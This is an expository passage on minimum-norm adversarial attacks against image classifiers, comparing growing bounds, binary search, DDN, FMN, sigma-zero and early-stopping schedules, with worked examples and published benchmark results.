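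The amount of computation also depends on the number of iterations at each bound. A growing attack that spends 10 iterations at each of 16 bounds uses 160 iterations, the same as a binary search with four runs of 40 iterations each. A grid search, which runs a separate fixed-budget attack at every bound on a list, would need 640 iterations for 16 runs of 40 iterations each.

Binary search saves runs by assuming that an attack that succeeds at one bound will succeed at every larger one. But an attack can succeed at 5/255 and fail at 8/255, even though the larger bound allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Suppose the attack succeeds at 5, 6 and 7, fails at 8, and succeeds again from 9 upwards. Binary search tests 8 first, moves to the upper half and eventually returns 9. An attack that grows the bound in whole steps stops at 5 if it finds the same perturbations. A grid search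 also finds 5, and it shows the failure at 8, which would warn the tester that the attack is unreliable.

Over a wide range, binary search can still take much less computation. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) used it to measure robustness to universal perturbations, each of which must fool the model on many images. The search covered L∞ bounds from 0 to 255 in 10 rounds, which narrowed the range to about 0.25. On CIFAR-10, each round was a PGD run of 200 iterations. Growing the bound from 1 to 255 would take 254 increases in steps of 1, or 59 with a factor of 1.1.

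Mummadi and colleagues made the step sizes proportional to the bound ε. The steps shrank but always added up to 4ε, so the perturbation could reach the bound in every round, and a failure at a large ε didn't simply mean that the steps were too small. They reported the smallest perturbation found anywhere in the search that fooled the model on 75% of images. For an undefended CIFAR-10 model, this upper bound was 14.9 steps.

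### Continuing or starting again

When the bound grows, the attack can continue from its latest perturbation or start again from the original image. Continuing takes fewer iterations. With α = 1 and bounds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16, a pixel value needs one more iteration to reach each new bound, or 16 in total. Starting again each time takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 iterations.

Whether continuing also finds smaller perturbations depends on the model. For example, a two-class classifier might give the correct answer while a linear score w·x + b is positive. As with the fast gradient sign method, the strongest L∞ attack moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The best direction is therefore −sign(w) for every ε. (A pixel stops if it reaches the end of its valid range, but the directions of the others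 don't change.) If the score is 10 and the absolute weights sum to 4 per pixel step, the attack fails at a bound of 2 steps and succeeds at 3, whether it continues or starts again. A fixed-budget attack at 3 finds the same perturbation, so growing the bound shows that 3 steps are enough but can't improve the attack.

With three classes, the best direction can change with ε even if every score is linear. Suppose an image has two pixels, and δ₁ and δ₂ are their changes in steps. The correct class leads class A by 2.5 − δ₁ and class B by 6 + 2δ₁ − 2δ₂. When ε is below about 1.17 steps, the best attack raises the first pixel to reduce the lead over A. Above that, the best attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second to reduce the lead over B. The smallest whole-number bound at which an attack succeeds is 2, where δ = (−2, 2) puts B ahead by 2.

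Now suppose the attack always pushes towards the closest rival class. From the original image it raises the first pixel, since A is closer. That direction is best only while the bound is small, but the attack continues in it when the bound grows to 2. It fails there because A is still half a step behind the correct class, and succeeds only at 3. Restarting from the original image doesn't help, because the attack raises the first pixel again. If it restarts from a random point within the bound of 2, it has about a 22% chance of landing where B is closer, and from there it succeeds.

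The opposite can also happen. If the correct class's lead over B starts at 13 instead of 6, the attack can't reach B within a bound of 3. The attack that continues towards A succeeds at 3, but about 5% of random starts at that bound lead towards B and fail.

Neural networks can have many such competing directions, but there is still a reason to start with a small bound. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the search for the highest loss becomes more concave within a smaller bound, more like climbing a hill with a single peak, and therefore easier. However, a peak found there may not lead to the best perturbation at a larger bound. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021), which attacks models that classify three-dimensional shapes, also starts each stage from the previous solution, but it shrinks the bound. It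 argues that the looser bound at the start helps the attack avoid poor local solutions. The two arguments favour opposite schedules, so neither is enough to decide how a growing attack should start each stage.

A cautious tester can run the attack at each bound from both the previous perturbation and at least one random point. This takes more computation, but if the random start succeeds at a bound where the run from the previous perturbation fails, that is direct evidence that starting from the previous perturbation was hindering the attack.

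### Growing something other than the bound

Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, grow the altered area. Their attack first changes only a border one pixel wide, then widens it one pixel at a time, up to about 40 pixels. With each widening, it restarts from the original image and multiplies ε by 0.75, until ε reaches a minimum. This is meant to spread a weaker change over more of the image, near the edges, where people tend to look less.

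In this attack, ε is the step size, not an L∞ bound on the total change. Each iteration adds ε·sign(g) to the border, and the published algorithm never clips the result to within ε of the original. For six of the models, ε started at 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and fell to 3. With up to 15 iterations at each width, a pixel could change by up to 150 in the narrowest border and up to 45 in a wide one.

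The attack stops when the model's answer is wrong and either ε is at its minimum or the peak signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 40 decibels. This ratio compares the largest possible pixel value with the average size of the change, so a higher ratio means less distortion. Averaged over all the models, the attack succeeded on 55.8% of images when the border was 5 pixels wide, 81.6% at 10 pixels and 95.2% at 20 pixels. A 20-pixel border covers about a third of the image.

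Alrasheedi and Zhong also attacked the whole image with a fixed step of 3. On six convolutional networks, this gave peak signal-to-noise ratios of about 36 to 38 decibels, while the border attack gave 38 to 41. But a single step of 3 on every pixel value limits the ratio to about 38.6, and a step of 1 would have raised that limit to about 48. The comparison therefore doesn't show that growing a border causes less distortion than attacking the whole image with small steps.

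Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, grow the perturbation and then trim it. Their method uses only the model's output probabilities. It repeatedly picks a pixel value at random and raises it slightly, keeping the change unless this worsens an objective that rewards a lower probability for the correct class. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the method takes each changed value in turn and uses binary search to find the smallest change that still produces a wrong answer. The limit on each value stays fixed at the full pixel range while the perturbation grows.

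Zarzecki and Arabas designed their method to show that the attack problem has many local solutions. They ran it with at least 100 random seeds per image, and different seeds often produced perturbations that used different pixels and had different sizes. This happens because the second phase can shrink the changes made during growth but can't replace them with changes to better pixels. A tester who wants a small perturbation should therefore run the method several times and keep the smallest one it produces.

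The binary search in their published algorithm rounds each midpoint down to a whole number, although the images use a 0-to-1 scale. The midpoint between 0 and 0.3 therefore rounds to 0, so the search can only remove a change completely or leave it as it is. The search works as intended if the code stores the changes in whole steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

Raising the perturbation bound over training epochs has had mixed results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) found that training on MNIST with a fixed L∞ bound failed above about 0.35 on the 0-to-1 scale. When the bound instead rose from 0 by 0.01 per epoch, the model reached 91% accuracy against attacks at 0.4, compared with 15% for a model trained at a fixed 0.3. On CIFAR-10, models trained with linear and exponential schedules either had poor accuracy under attack or overfitted.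 A single jump from 8/255 to 16/255 helped, raising accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87% to 75%. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) combined a fixed bound with a rising one, holding it at a quarter of its maximum for the first quarter of training and then raising it linearly until the last epoch. It credits the fixed phase with faster gains in robustness and the rising phase with more stable training. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which trains at half the bound first, argues that a large bound makes the gradients small early in training, so the model can get stuck. That explanation applies to training the model's weights, which don't change during an attack.

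## Letting success and failure set the bound

A preset schedule can only raise the bound, so it must start below the smallest successful perturbation and usually stops somewhat above it. A feedback rule raises the bound after each failure and lowers it after each success. The attack can therefore start with a bound that is too high or too low, and it keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success.

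### The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced such an attack, DDN, as a faster alternative to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss. If the weight on the loss, C, is too small, the perturbation doesn't fool the model, and if C is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. On MNIST, the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so the Carlini–Wagner attack must search for C separately for each image.

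DDN has no such weight. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and success or failure determines its size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attack starts with δ₀ = 0 and ε₀ = 1. Iteration t has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image x_{t−1} and rescale it to an L2 length of α.
2. Add the result to the perturbation δ_{t−1}.
3. If the model gets x_{t−1} wrong, set ε_t = (1 − γ)ε_{t−1}. Otherwise set ε_t = (1 + γ)ε_{t−1}.
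4. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 norm is exactly ε_t, and add it to the original x.
5. Clip each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 and, for 8-bit images, round it. The result is x_t.

After the last iteration, DDN returns the successful image with the smallest distance from x.

The rescaling in step 1 is needed because a trained model is often almost certain of the correct answer at first, so the loss starts very low. The loss and the gradient can then grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack, which makes it hard to find one suitable step size. The model has already processed x_{t−1} to produce the gradient, and the test in step 3 reuses that result, so only the final image needs an additional run of the model.

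PGD projects onto a ball, which shortens perturbations that exceed the bound and leaves the rest unchanged. Step 4 projects onto a sphere, so it also lengthens perturbations that fall short of the bound. If the bound is 1 and the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4, 0), with a norm of 0.5, the ball leaves it unchanged and the sphere turns it into (0.6, 0.8, 0). The perturbation's norm therefore always equals the bound, so raising the bound always allows a larger perturbation to be tested. With a ball and small steps, raising the bound may have no effect because the perturbation may not reach it.

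The pixel clip can still make the perturbation smaller. If the first pixel's original value is 0.9, its change falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the norm falls from 1 to about 0.81. DDN therefore compares the measured distances rather than the values of ε_t when it chooses which image to return.

The published description is ambiguous about step 2. In the text, each step starts from the projected point, but in the printed algorithm, the step is added to the perturbation as it was before rescaling. The version in the text is probably the intended one, because the perturbation stored by the printed algorithm can become very long. Rony and colleagues reduce α from 1 to 0.01 during a run, so 100 steps in the same direction would add up to about 50, and a final step of 0.01 would hardly turn the perturbation. Starting from a projected perturbation with a norm of 0.13, the same step could turn it by about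 4 degrees.

### How fast the bound moves

Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so the bound doubles after 15 failures in a row and halves after 14 successes in a row. If the smallest successful perturbation has a norm of 0.13, which is typical of their CIFAR-10 results, the attack needs about 40 successes in a row to bring the bound down from 1 to that level.

One increase and one decrease together multiply the bound by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², which is 0.9975 here, so the search is much finer than its individual 5% changes. Suppose the direction has settled and the model misclassifies the input whenever the norm exceeds 1. The first success may come at a norm of almost 1.05. The bound then falls below 1, the attack fails, and the next success comes at a norm 0.25% smaller than the last. After about 20 such pairs, the successful norm is within 0.25% of the threshold. A preset schedule that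 stops at its first success would need a growth factor of 1.0025 to guarantee the same precision, and would take 278 increases to double the bound.

The value of γ comes from 8-bit rounding. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one value by 1/255, which gives an L2 norm of 1/255. Before rounding, the change must be below 1.5/255, or it would round to two steps. If the attack succeeds in all T iterations, the bound ends at ε₀(1 − γ)^T, so Rony and colleagues require

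$$\varepsilon_0(1-\gamma)^T < \frac{1.5}{255} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma > 1 - \left(\frac{1.5}{255\,\varepsilon_0}\right)^{1/T}$$

With ε₀ = 1 and T = 100, γ must be above about 0.0501, which the paper rounds to 0.05. This falls slightly short. The first iteration always raises the bound, because the model classifies the original image correctly, so the lowest bound after 100 iterations is 1.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 1.67/255. Three more iterations would be enough. The difference matters only for images where changing one value by a single step fools the model.

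With 1,000 iterations, the formula would permit a γ of about 0.005 and so a finer search, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 for every run length. They also set no final bound for these attacks. After 83 failures in a row, ε_t exceeds 55.4, the largest L2 change that a 32 × 32 colour image allows. A tester with an ε_max can cap the bound there or afterwards discard successful perturbations larger than ε_max.

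### DDN against the Carlini–Wagner attack

Rony and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine values of C and up to 10,000 iterations for each value. The table compares it with DDN at 100 iterations.

| Dataset | Attack | Average gradient computations | Median L2 norm | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
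| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 1.412 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.451 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 0.145 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.133 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 0.398 | 35.5 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.323 | 9.9 minutes |

DDN's median perturbation was about 3% larger on MNIST, 8% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 19% smaller on ImageNet. The ten-minute ImageNet run failed on 0.4% of the images. With 300 iterations, DDN succeeded on all the images in about half an hour. Raising the number of iterations from 100 to 1,000 reduced the median perturbation by only about 1% on each dataset.

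Much of the Carlini–Wagner attack's computation goes into searching for C. When Rony and colleagues limited the attack to 100 iterations with one value of C, its median perturbation on ImageNet rose to 0.959, about three times DDN's. They had tuned the Carlini–Wagner settings for each dataset but used the same DDN settings throughout. The gap was wider for targeted attacks. Against the hardest target class for each MNIST image, the 100-iteration Carlini–Wagner attack with one C succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 100% for DDN.

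DDN did not always find the smallest perturbation. DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the estimated boundary, had a lower median on ImageNet, 0.266, but failed on 1.5% of the images. DDN also missed some small perturbations on the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks. At an L2 bound of 1.5, DDN alone left the model with 69.9% accuracy. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered this to 67.3%.

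### FMN estimates the distance first

DDN works only with the L2 norm, and it starts every image at the same bound. The FMN attack from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* removes both limitations. It works with L2, L∞, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L0 norm (the number of changed values).

FMN uses the margin m, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the model errs. Until the first success, FMN treats the margin as a linear function and sets the bound to

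$$\varepsilon_t = \|\delta_{t-1}\|_p + \frac{m(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla m(x_{t-1})\|_q}$$

The first term is the size of the current perturbation. The second estimates the remaining distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. It is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce the margin. This rate is the sum of the absolute gradient entries for L∞, the L2 norm of the gradient for L2, and the largest absolute gradient entry for L1.

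In the earlier two-class example, the linear score was 10 and the absolute weights summed to 4 per pixel step. FMN would set its first bound to 10/4 = 2.5 steps, exactly the distance to the boundary. A network's margin isn't linear, so the estimate can be wrong. Where the margin is almost flat, dividing by the near-zero gradient makes the estimated distance very large.

After the first success, FMN multiplies the bound by 1 + γ_t when it fails and by 1 − γ_t when it succeeds. After a success, it also lowers the bound to the norm of the best perturbation so far, if that is smaller. This corrects bounds that were estimated too high. If the bound was estimated at 50, γ_t is 0.05, and the attack succeeds with a norm of 3, the bound drops to 3 instead of 47.5.

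The adjustment factor shrinks during the run, following half a cosine wave from γ₀ to a final value γ_T:

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_T + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_T)\left(1 + \cos\frac{t\pi}{T}\right)$$

With γ₀ = 0.05, γ_T = 0.0001 and 1,000 iterations, the factor is about 0.025 halfway through and 0.0013 at iteration 900. The bound can therefore settle very close to the boundary, but it can't move far late in the run. If all of the last 100 iterations succeed, the bound falls by only about 5%, whereas 100 successes under DDN would lower it by more than 99%. An attack that finds a much better direction near the end can therefore make little use of it.

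FMN projects the perturbation onto a ball. Under L0, for example, it keeps the ε_t largest changes and sets the others to zero. The FMN paper argues that always stretching the perturbation to fill the bound, as DDN does, would hinder the search under norms other than L2, especially sparse ones.

The experiments covered four MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models, with 1,000 images per dataset. Each attack ran the model at least 1,000 times per image. When the experimenters chose the best settings separately for each image, FMN's median L2 perturbation was smaller than DDN's on five models, equal on one and larger on one. With a single setting per dataset, which is closer to normal use, each attack did better on three models and they tied on the seventh. FMN's largest gains came under L1. On one MNIST model with provable protection, its median was 1.96, compared with 5.44 for the best competing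 attack.

FMN also converged quickly on the CIFAR-10 models. In untargeted L2 and L∞ attacks, it needed at most 28 queries to come within 10% of its final result. It needed 190 queries on the protected MNIST model under L2 and 631 under L1.

### Tuning FMN

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed settings make attacks look weaker than they are. They rebuilt the L∞ version of FMN so that a tester can replace its loss, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and step-size schedule. They also replaced the initial distance estimate with an infinite bound, so nothing restricts the perturbation until the attack first succeeds. In preliminary tests, the estimate had saved queries early on but made little difference to the final result.

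For each of 12 combinations of components, HO-FMN tries 32 groups of settings on a batch of 128 images. It chooses the first eight almost at random. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation from the settings, and uses it to choose the other 24. Tuning took about 263 seconds per combination, so all 12 would take about 53 minutes for each target model.

Mura and colleagues tested the three best combinations on 1,000 new images for each of nine robust CIFAR-10 models. At 8/255, the best of the three reduced accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original FMN did. They also compared these results with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and forms part of AutoAttack. HO-FMN left lower accuracy than APGD on seven of the nine models, but the difference on one was a single image, and the largest gap was 14 images out of 1,000. HO-FMN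 also had three attempts at each model to APGD's two, so these small differences don't establish that either is generally stronger.

HO-FMN's advantage is clearer in running time. On 128 images, one run took about 5 seconds and gave a median L∞ perturbation of 0.053. APGD needed a binary search over ε, which took 15 to 16 seconds to reach its best median of 0.054. By the end, the search was testing bounds 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, so the difference in medians is too small to mean much. These times also exclude HO-FMN's tuning, which mainly makes the attack stronger. Compared with the full five-round search, tuning one combination saves time overall only after about 20 batches, or roughly 2,500 images.

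### Adapting the projection for sparse changes

An L0 attack tries to change as few values as possible. Counting changed values gives a gradient method nothing to follow, because a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Minimising this sum still leaves many tiny changes, so in every iteration σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold τ to zero. With τ = 0.3, for example, the changes (0.5, 0.31, 0.1) become (0.5, 0.31, 0).

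When the attack makes the model err, σ-zero raises the threshold τ, which removes more of the small changes. When the attack fails, σ-zero lowers τ, which keeps more of them. Each adjustment is 0.01 times the step size, which starts at 1 and shrinks along a cosine curve. τ starts at 0.3, so about 30 early failures would bring it close to zero. The same τ can leave five or five hundred changed values, so it is not a perturbation budget.

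The loss function also depends on whether the attack has succeeded. Once the model answers incorrectly, the margin term becomes zero, and the gradient only reduces the number of changed values. If this reduction makes the model answer correctly again, the margin term becomes nonzero again.

σ-zero found smaller perturbations than FMN on every model in the main comparison. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, the median number of changed values fell from 52 to 32 out of 3,072, and on one ImageNet model it fell from 58 to 23. The closest competitor in size was the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an image that already fools the model and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On another ImageNet model, that attack changed a median of 14 values and took 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero changed 13 and took less than 3 seconds.

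The feedback on τ was probably not the main reason for these gains. In the component test on CIFAR-10 models, the attack without any projection changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 input values. Adding the projection removed most of those changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues say that adapting τ fine-tunes the result and makes the initial settings matter less.

### How the attacks rank against each other

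The comparisons so far come from each attack's developers. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, tested 102 implementations under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It covered five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models and used each implementation's default settings except where these had to change to fit the limit.

The benchmark scores an attack by its whole curve of accuracy against ε. Cinà and colleagues build a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the reference, and less if it needs larger perturbations. The attacks in the benchmark may all miss the smallest possible perturbation, so a score near 100% doesn't prove that an attack finds it.

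Fixed-budget attacks used the doubling and binary search described earlier, starting from a bound of 1/255 for L∞ or 1 for L2. If the first run succeeds, the search halves the bound until a run fails. The search allows ten complete runs, each short enough that all ten fit within the total limit. It also uses feedback to set the bound, but changes it between runs, whereas DDN and FMN change it after every iteration.

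Neither approach was better under every norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. DDN also ranked first under L2 on ImageNet. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, a targeted version of APGD ranked first with 97.6%, and Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method scored 94.6%. FMN wasn't in the top five there, but it ranked third under L∞ on ImageNet with just over 98%, compared with 99.2% for the top attack. Under L0, σ-zero ranked first on both datasets, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.3% for FMN, and 99.8% on ImageNet. The comparison didn't include HO-FMN.

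The choice of software could matter much more than these differences. Under L2 on ImageNet, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9% and the original scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two used different loss functions, and that many implementations return the last image instead of the best one. Returning the last image would be especially harmful in a feedback attack, because the bound moves back and forth across the decision boundary and the last image often fails.

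### Feedback or a preset schedule

None of the attacks in AttackBench uses a preset growing bound, so we can only estimate how many iterations feedback saves. Suppose a tester wants to find thresholds anywhere between L2 norms of 0.1 and 3, to within 0.25%. A preset schedule that precise needs about 1,360 increases to cover the range. DDN starts at 1 and needs at most about 45 iterations to reach either end, then about 40 more to refine the result. These estimates assume that the direction of the perturbation has settled and that one iteration at each bound is enough, so real attacks would need more. DDN's advantage shrinks if the tester needs only whole steps of 1/255 over a narrow range.

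The preset schedule can also save computation by stopping at the first success, whereas DDN and FMN use all their iterations on every image. The adversarial examples that DDN and FMN find lie just beyond the decision boundary, where perturbations tend to transfer poorly to other models.

A feedback rule also raises the bound after a failed attack whether the bound was too small or the perturbation pointed in a poor direction. In the earlier three-class example, feedback could reduce the result from 3 steps to just over 2.5, but the attack would still push towards class A, even though a change of just over 1.5 steps would reach class B.

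Attacks can go wrong in a similar way on real models. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, DDN's median L2 perturbation was 1.71 even with the best settings for each image, while FMN's was 1.23. DDN therefore settled on perturbations that were much too large for many images. FMN did worse than DDN on the MNIST model with provable protection, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* suggests that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps.

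Success can also be misleading if the model's answers are partly random. Suppose a defence adds noise to each input, and a certain small perturbation fools the model only 5% of the time. Over 40 iterations with perturbations of about that size, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. DDN would return that lucky result as its best. A preset schedule that stops at the first success has the same weakness.

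A lucky success can also disrupt the rest of an FMN run. Suppose the model reliably errs only above a norm of 1, but FMN once succeeds at 0.5. Every later success at about 1 then resets the bound to 0.5, the norm of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Returning to 1 takes 15 failures when γ_t is 0.05, and almost 700 once γ_t has shrunk to 0.001. DDN recovers quickly because it lowers the bound by only 5% after each success.

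For a randomised model, the tester should therefore run the model several times on each candidate and count a success only if it errs in most of the runs. This needs extra forward passes but no extra gradients. The final image needs new runs, because the attack selected it partly on chance results in the earlier ones.

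## Deciding when to stop, and what stopping saves

An attack with a growing bound can run until the bound reaches ε_max, stop at the model's first wrong answer, or continue until the model is wrong by a chosen margin. In the earlier two-class example, the score starts at 10 and falls by 4 for each pixel step of L∞ change, and a negative score means a wrong answer. Suppose the bound rises one step at a time to an ε_max of 8, and a second model has the same weights but starts from a score of 14.

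| Stopping rule | L∞ change | Score of the attacked model | Score of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Margin of 10 | 5 | −10 | −6 |
| ε_max | 8 | −22 | −18 |

Stopping at the first success gives the smallest change, but the second model still classifies that image correctly. A margin of 10 is enough to fool both models. Running to ε_max also fools both, but it returns the same 8-step change as a fixed bound of 8.

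Stopping early also saves computation. Suppose an attack raises its bound by one step per iteration up to 16, and first succeeds on five images at 2, 3, 3, 12 and 14 steps. Running all five to the end takes 80 iterations. Stopping each at its first success takes 34, and cuts the average change from 16 steps to 6.8. If the code processes the whole batch until the last attack succeeds, it still computes 70 iterations, so it should remove each image once the attack on it succeeds. Images on which the attack fails always use the full run, so stopping early saves less on a robust model.

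The code should also classify each original image before the attack starts. If the model already misclassifies an image, the smallest successful perturbation is zero, and counting that image as a success inflates the attack's success rate.

### Growing steps with early stopping

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, combined early stopping with a schedule of step sizes. Their attack starts from the original image and takes sign steps of size

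$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T}$$

where the coefficients η_t set the shape of the schedule. The steps add up to ε, so no value can change by more than ε and the attack needs no projection. In the main version, the coefficients rise linearly. If η_t = t/T, the largest possible change after t iterations is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{t(t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

With ε = 8 pixel steps and T = 100, the first iteration moves each value by about 0.0016 of a step and the last by about 0.16.

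After each iteration, the attack rounds a copy of the image to whole pixel values. Once the copy differs from the original, the attack runs the model on it and stops if the copy fools the model. On this schedule, every value rounds back to the original until iteration 25, when the steps add up to 0.51, just over the 0.5 needed to round to a new value. A value changes at that point only if its gradient sign has hardly ever reversed, so the early iterations determine which values change.

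The printed algorithm has two errors to fix before implementing the attack. It stops an untargeted attack when the model's answer is still correct, which is the opposite of what the text describes. It also omits the clip to the range 0 to 255.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and four classifiers, with ε = 8 and T = 100. It succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of the images, with an average L2 norm between 0.89 and 0.99 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The reported L∞ norm was 1/255 for all four models, so the largest pixel change in a typical adversarial image was about one-eighth of the nominal budget of 8/255. On ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34.2 iterations on average, when the steps had added up to only about 0.95.

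Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one step gives an L2 norm of about 1.52. The norm of 0.89 on ResNet-50 therefore corresponds to changing about a third of the values by one step each. Targeted attacks, which aimed for the class the model rated least likely, succeeded on every image but needed a larger average L2 norm of 1.42.

These results are only indirect evidence about growing bounds, because the attack schedules its step sizes and never clips to a moving bound. The sum of the steps so far does limit how far each value can change, but a value whose gradient sign reverses even once can never reach that limit again. Under a growing clip bound with larger steps, it could reach the bound again within a few iterations. A growing bound would therefore probably change more of the values whose gradient signs keep reversing, giving a larger L2 norm for the same L∞ norm.

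### How much the stop contributes

Li and colleagues tested the two parts of their attack separately on ResNet-50, with ε = 2/255.

| Attack | Average iterations | Success rate | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 100.0% | 2.44 |
| PGD with scheduled steps | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| PGD with early stopping | 9.9 | 100.0% | 1.60 |
| Both | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

Scheduled steps alone reduced the L2 norm by 28% and early stopping alone by 34%. Together they reduced it by 65%.

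The first reduction doesn't show that growing steps are better than constant ones, because the scheduled version differs from ordinary PGD in the total length of its steps as well as their pattern. Ordinary PGD can take steps that add up to far more than ε, so most values end up at the bound even if their gradient signs sometimes reverse. When the steps add up to exactly ε, only values whose gradient sign never reverses can reach the bound.

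Step size may also explain why early stopping alone did not achieve a smaller L2 norm. Li and colleagues describe ordinary PGD as changing pixel values in whole steps. If the attack did so here, its first iteration changed almost every value by one step, giving an L2 norm of about 1.52. That was the minimum even if the attack stopped immediately, and the measured average was only slightly higher, at 1.60. Finer steps let the attack stop when fewer values had changed.

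The smaller norm took more computation. The full attack used almost six times as many iterations as early stopping alone, because with ε = 2 its steps can't change a rounded image before iteration 50. A larger ε shortens this wait by making the steps larger, while a larger T lengthens it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the two settings. The success rate stayed at 99% or above in most combinations, and performance dropped slightly only at T = 10.

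A second experiment compared schedule shapes. All versions used ε = 8, up to 100 iterations and early stopping, and all succeeded on every image. The average L2 norm was 0.96 with constant steps, 0.89 with linearly growing steps and 1.03 with linearly shrinking steps. Cosine schedules gave almost the same results, 0.90 when growing and 1.03 when shrinking.

Growing steps produced 7% less distortion than constant steps and 14% less than shrinking ones. In the first experiment, adding early stopping to scheduled steps reduced the distortion by 51%. The two experiments used different values of ε, but the shape of the schedule clearly mattered much less than the stopping rule. Li and colleagues suggest that growing steps did slightly better because the steps are still small when the attack stops, so it overshoots the decision boundary by less.

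### Shrinking steps without early stopping

The results for PGD with shrinking steps in *AdvAD*, mentioned earlier, show what happens when an attack takes small steps but doesn't stop early. Each run had 1,000 iterations and a bound of 8/255. The table gives the success rate and average L2 norm for three values of the step-size factor η, on ResNet-50 and two newer architectures.

| η | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer | VisionMamba |
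|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9%, 1.80 | 98.0%, 1.28 | 89.2%, 1.63 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.0%, 1.17 | 89.1%, 0.94 | 78.3%, 1.10 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

In the first two rows, the reported L∞ norms were between 1/255 and 4/255, so the steps rather than the bound limited the change. With the smallest η, the steps probably added up to less than one pixel level, and rounding would have removed most of the change.

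Ordinary PGD with the same bound produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 8.17 on ResNet-50, so small steps can greatly reduce distortion even if they shrink and the attack never stops early. Without early stopping, however, the total length of the steps has to suit the model. The setting that gave an L2 norm of 1.17 on ResNet-50 failed on more than a fifth of the images when used against VisionMamba. With early stopping, a tester can choose a generous total, and the attack will use only as much of it as each image requires. Li and colleagues' attack needed only one setting for its four models, although none was a Swin Transformer or VisionMamba.

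An attack can also pause instead of stopping. *AdvAD* introduces an attack that builds a perturbation gradually, with a procedure adapted from image-generating diffusion models. One version skips the update whenever the current image fools the model, and resumes if the model's answer becomes correct again. On ResNet-50, skipping reduced the number of updates from 1,000 to about 4 and the perturbation's L2 norm from 0.97 to 0.34. These results apply only to a model that accepts unrounded inputs, because rounding would erase most changes this small.

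### Transfer to other models

A perturbation that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) ran six minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. All six fooled it on every image, but the same perturbations succeeded between 0% and 5.6% of the time on four other models.

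All four of those models had defences against adversarial examples, so stopping close to the boundary isn't the only cause of the drop. An ordinary second classifier would probably be easier to fool. Still, one couldn't tell from the 100% white-box success rate how well the perturbations would work on other models.

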